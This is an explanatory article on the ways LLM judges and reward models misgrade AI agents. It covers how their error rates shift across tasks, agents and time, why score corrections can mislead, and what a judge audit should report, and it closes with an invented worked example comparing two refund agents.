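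A judge's error rates can change with the tasks. In *VeriCUA* (2026), the same judge passed 70% of successful runs and 15% of failed ones on Android phone tasks, but 75% and 28% on the desktop tasks of OSWorld. An agent that succeeded in 40% of the desktop tasks would get a raw score of 47%. Correcting that score with the error rates from the phone tasks would give 58%, which is further from the true 40% than the raw score is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes estimating the rates separately for groups of cases on which the judge's accuracy differs.

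A grader's error rates can also change with the agent it grades. Iyengar applied a fixed pass mark to the scores from 19 reward models, which grade answers with a number. With 16 of them, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. Setting a separate pass mark for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, removed the pattern. Tests that pass or fail a program can have the same problem, but they have no pass mark to adjust. On one set of programming problems, the basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions by the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those by GPT-4o.

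Iyengar presents the programming result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, who found that weaker models produce more false positives. But Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing solutions that are wrong. Even if a strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, it makes so few that most of its passing solutions are right.

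Correcting one model's score with the judge's error rates on another model can be worse than making no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points.

| Subject | True lead | Raw verdicts | Corrected with shared error rates | Prediction-powered inference |
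|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, s − w was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Family preference does not explain this, because Mistral Large is related to neither model. A newer Gemma model also underrated Gemma's answers when it was the judge.

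The shared correction was bound to make the error worse. If two agents have the same s and w, the formula divides the difference between their scores by s − w, which turns a small wrong difference into a large one and can't reverse a wrong ranking. The published figures fit a correction that used Qwen's error rates for both models. Prediction-powered inference used separate labels for each model and ranked the models correctly in biology, but it overstated Gemma's lead threefold.

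The judge can also change over time, as Mohammadi's reply-only judge did after a software update. The same could happen when a developer updates its model without renaming it.

Some teams try to correct a judge without measuring its errors, by removing a known bias such as a preference for long answers. This fails if length reflects quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that in one dataset people also gave longer summaries higher scores, so adjusting for length made it harder to find the best ones. The adjustment helped on a dataset where length was unrelated to quality.

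### What an audit of a judge should report

In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing model judges. As Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

- Run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary.
- Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
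- Use several judges, either with a separate one for each criterion or with at least two different models on the same output.

A judge could pass all three of these sensible checks and still give misleading results. It can make the same error every time, and different models can share a mistake. A chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa doesn't separate wrong passes from wrong fails, so it can't be used to correct a score.

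To fill this gap, Fiedler recommends that an audit give s, w and the difference between them, each with a margin of error, separately for every agent in a comparison. It should also state whether the published scores are raw or corrected, how many labels the correction used and which agents those labels came from. If s − w is small or differs clearly between agents, the team should make a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the best result. A correction can still mislead when these figures look reassuring. In mathematics, the margin of error for the difference in s − w between the two models included zero, but the shared correction produced a false lead for Qwen.

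Averages can hide a fault that the judge never catches, so Mohammadi recommends reporting paired discrimination separately for faults that the judge could see and faults that it could not. An audit should also state how it counted undecided cases. The verifier introduced in *VeriCUA* reached a verdict on 78% of OSWorld runs and was right on 88.7% of those, but its accuracy fell to 79.5% when undecided runs counted as failures. Dorner and colleagues note that leaving out undecided cases can bias a comparison if the judge is undecided more often about some models than others.

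The following invented audit covers two refund agents, with 300 labelled runs for each:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound runs passed | 135 of 150 (90%) | 132 of 150 (88%) |
| Faulty runs passed | 15 of 150 (10%) | 33 of 150 (22%) |
| Raw pass rate on new runs | 58% | 62% |
| Corrected success rate | 60% | 61% |

Agent B's four-point lead almost disappears after correction, because the judge passes more of B's faulty work than of the other agent's. The margin of error on the corrected difference is about 8 points either way, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of new runs. People could have got nearly the same margin without a judge by labelling 300 random runs of each agent. Combining those labels with the judge's grades through prediction-powered inference would have reduced the margin to about 5 points.

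At half an hour per run, the 600 labels would take about 300 hours. The team can reuse the measured error rates for later runs only while the agents, tasks and judge stay much the same. Labeling a small new set of runs after each major change would show whether the rates still hold.
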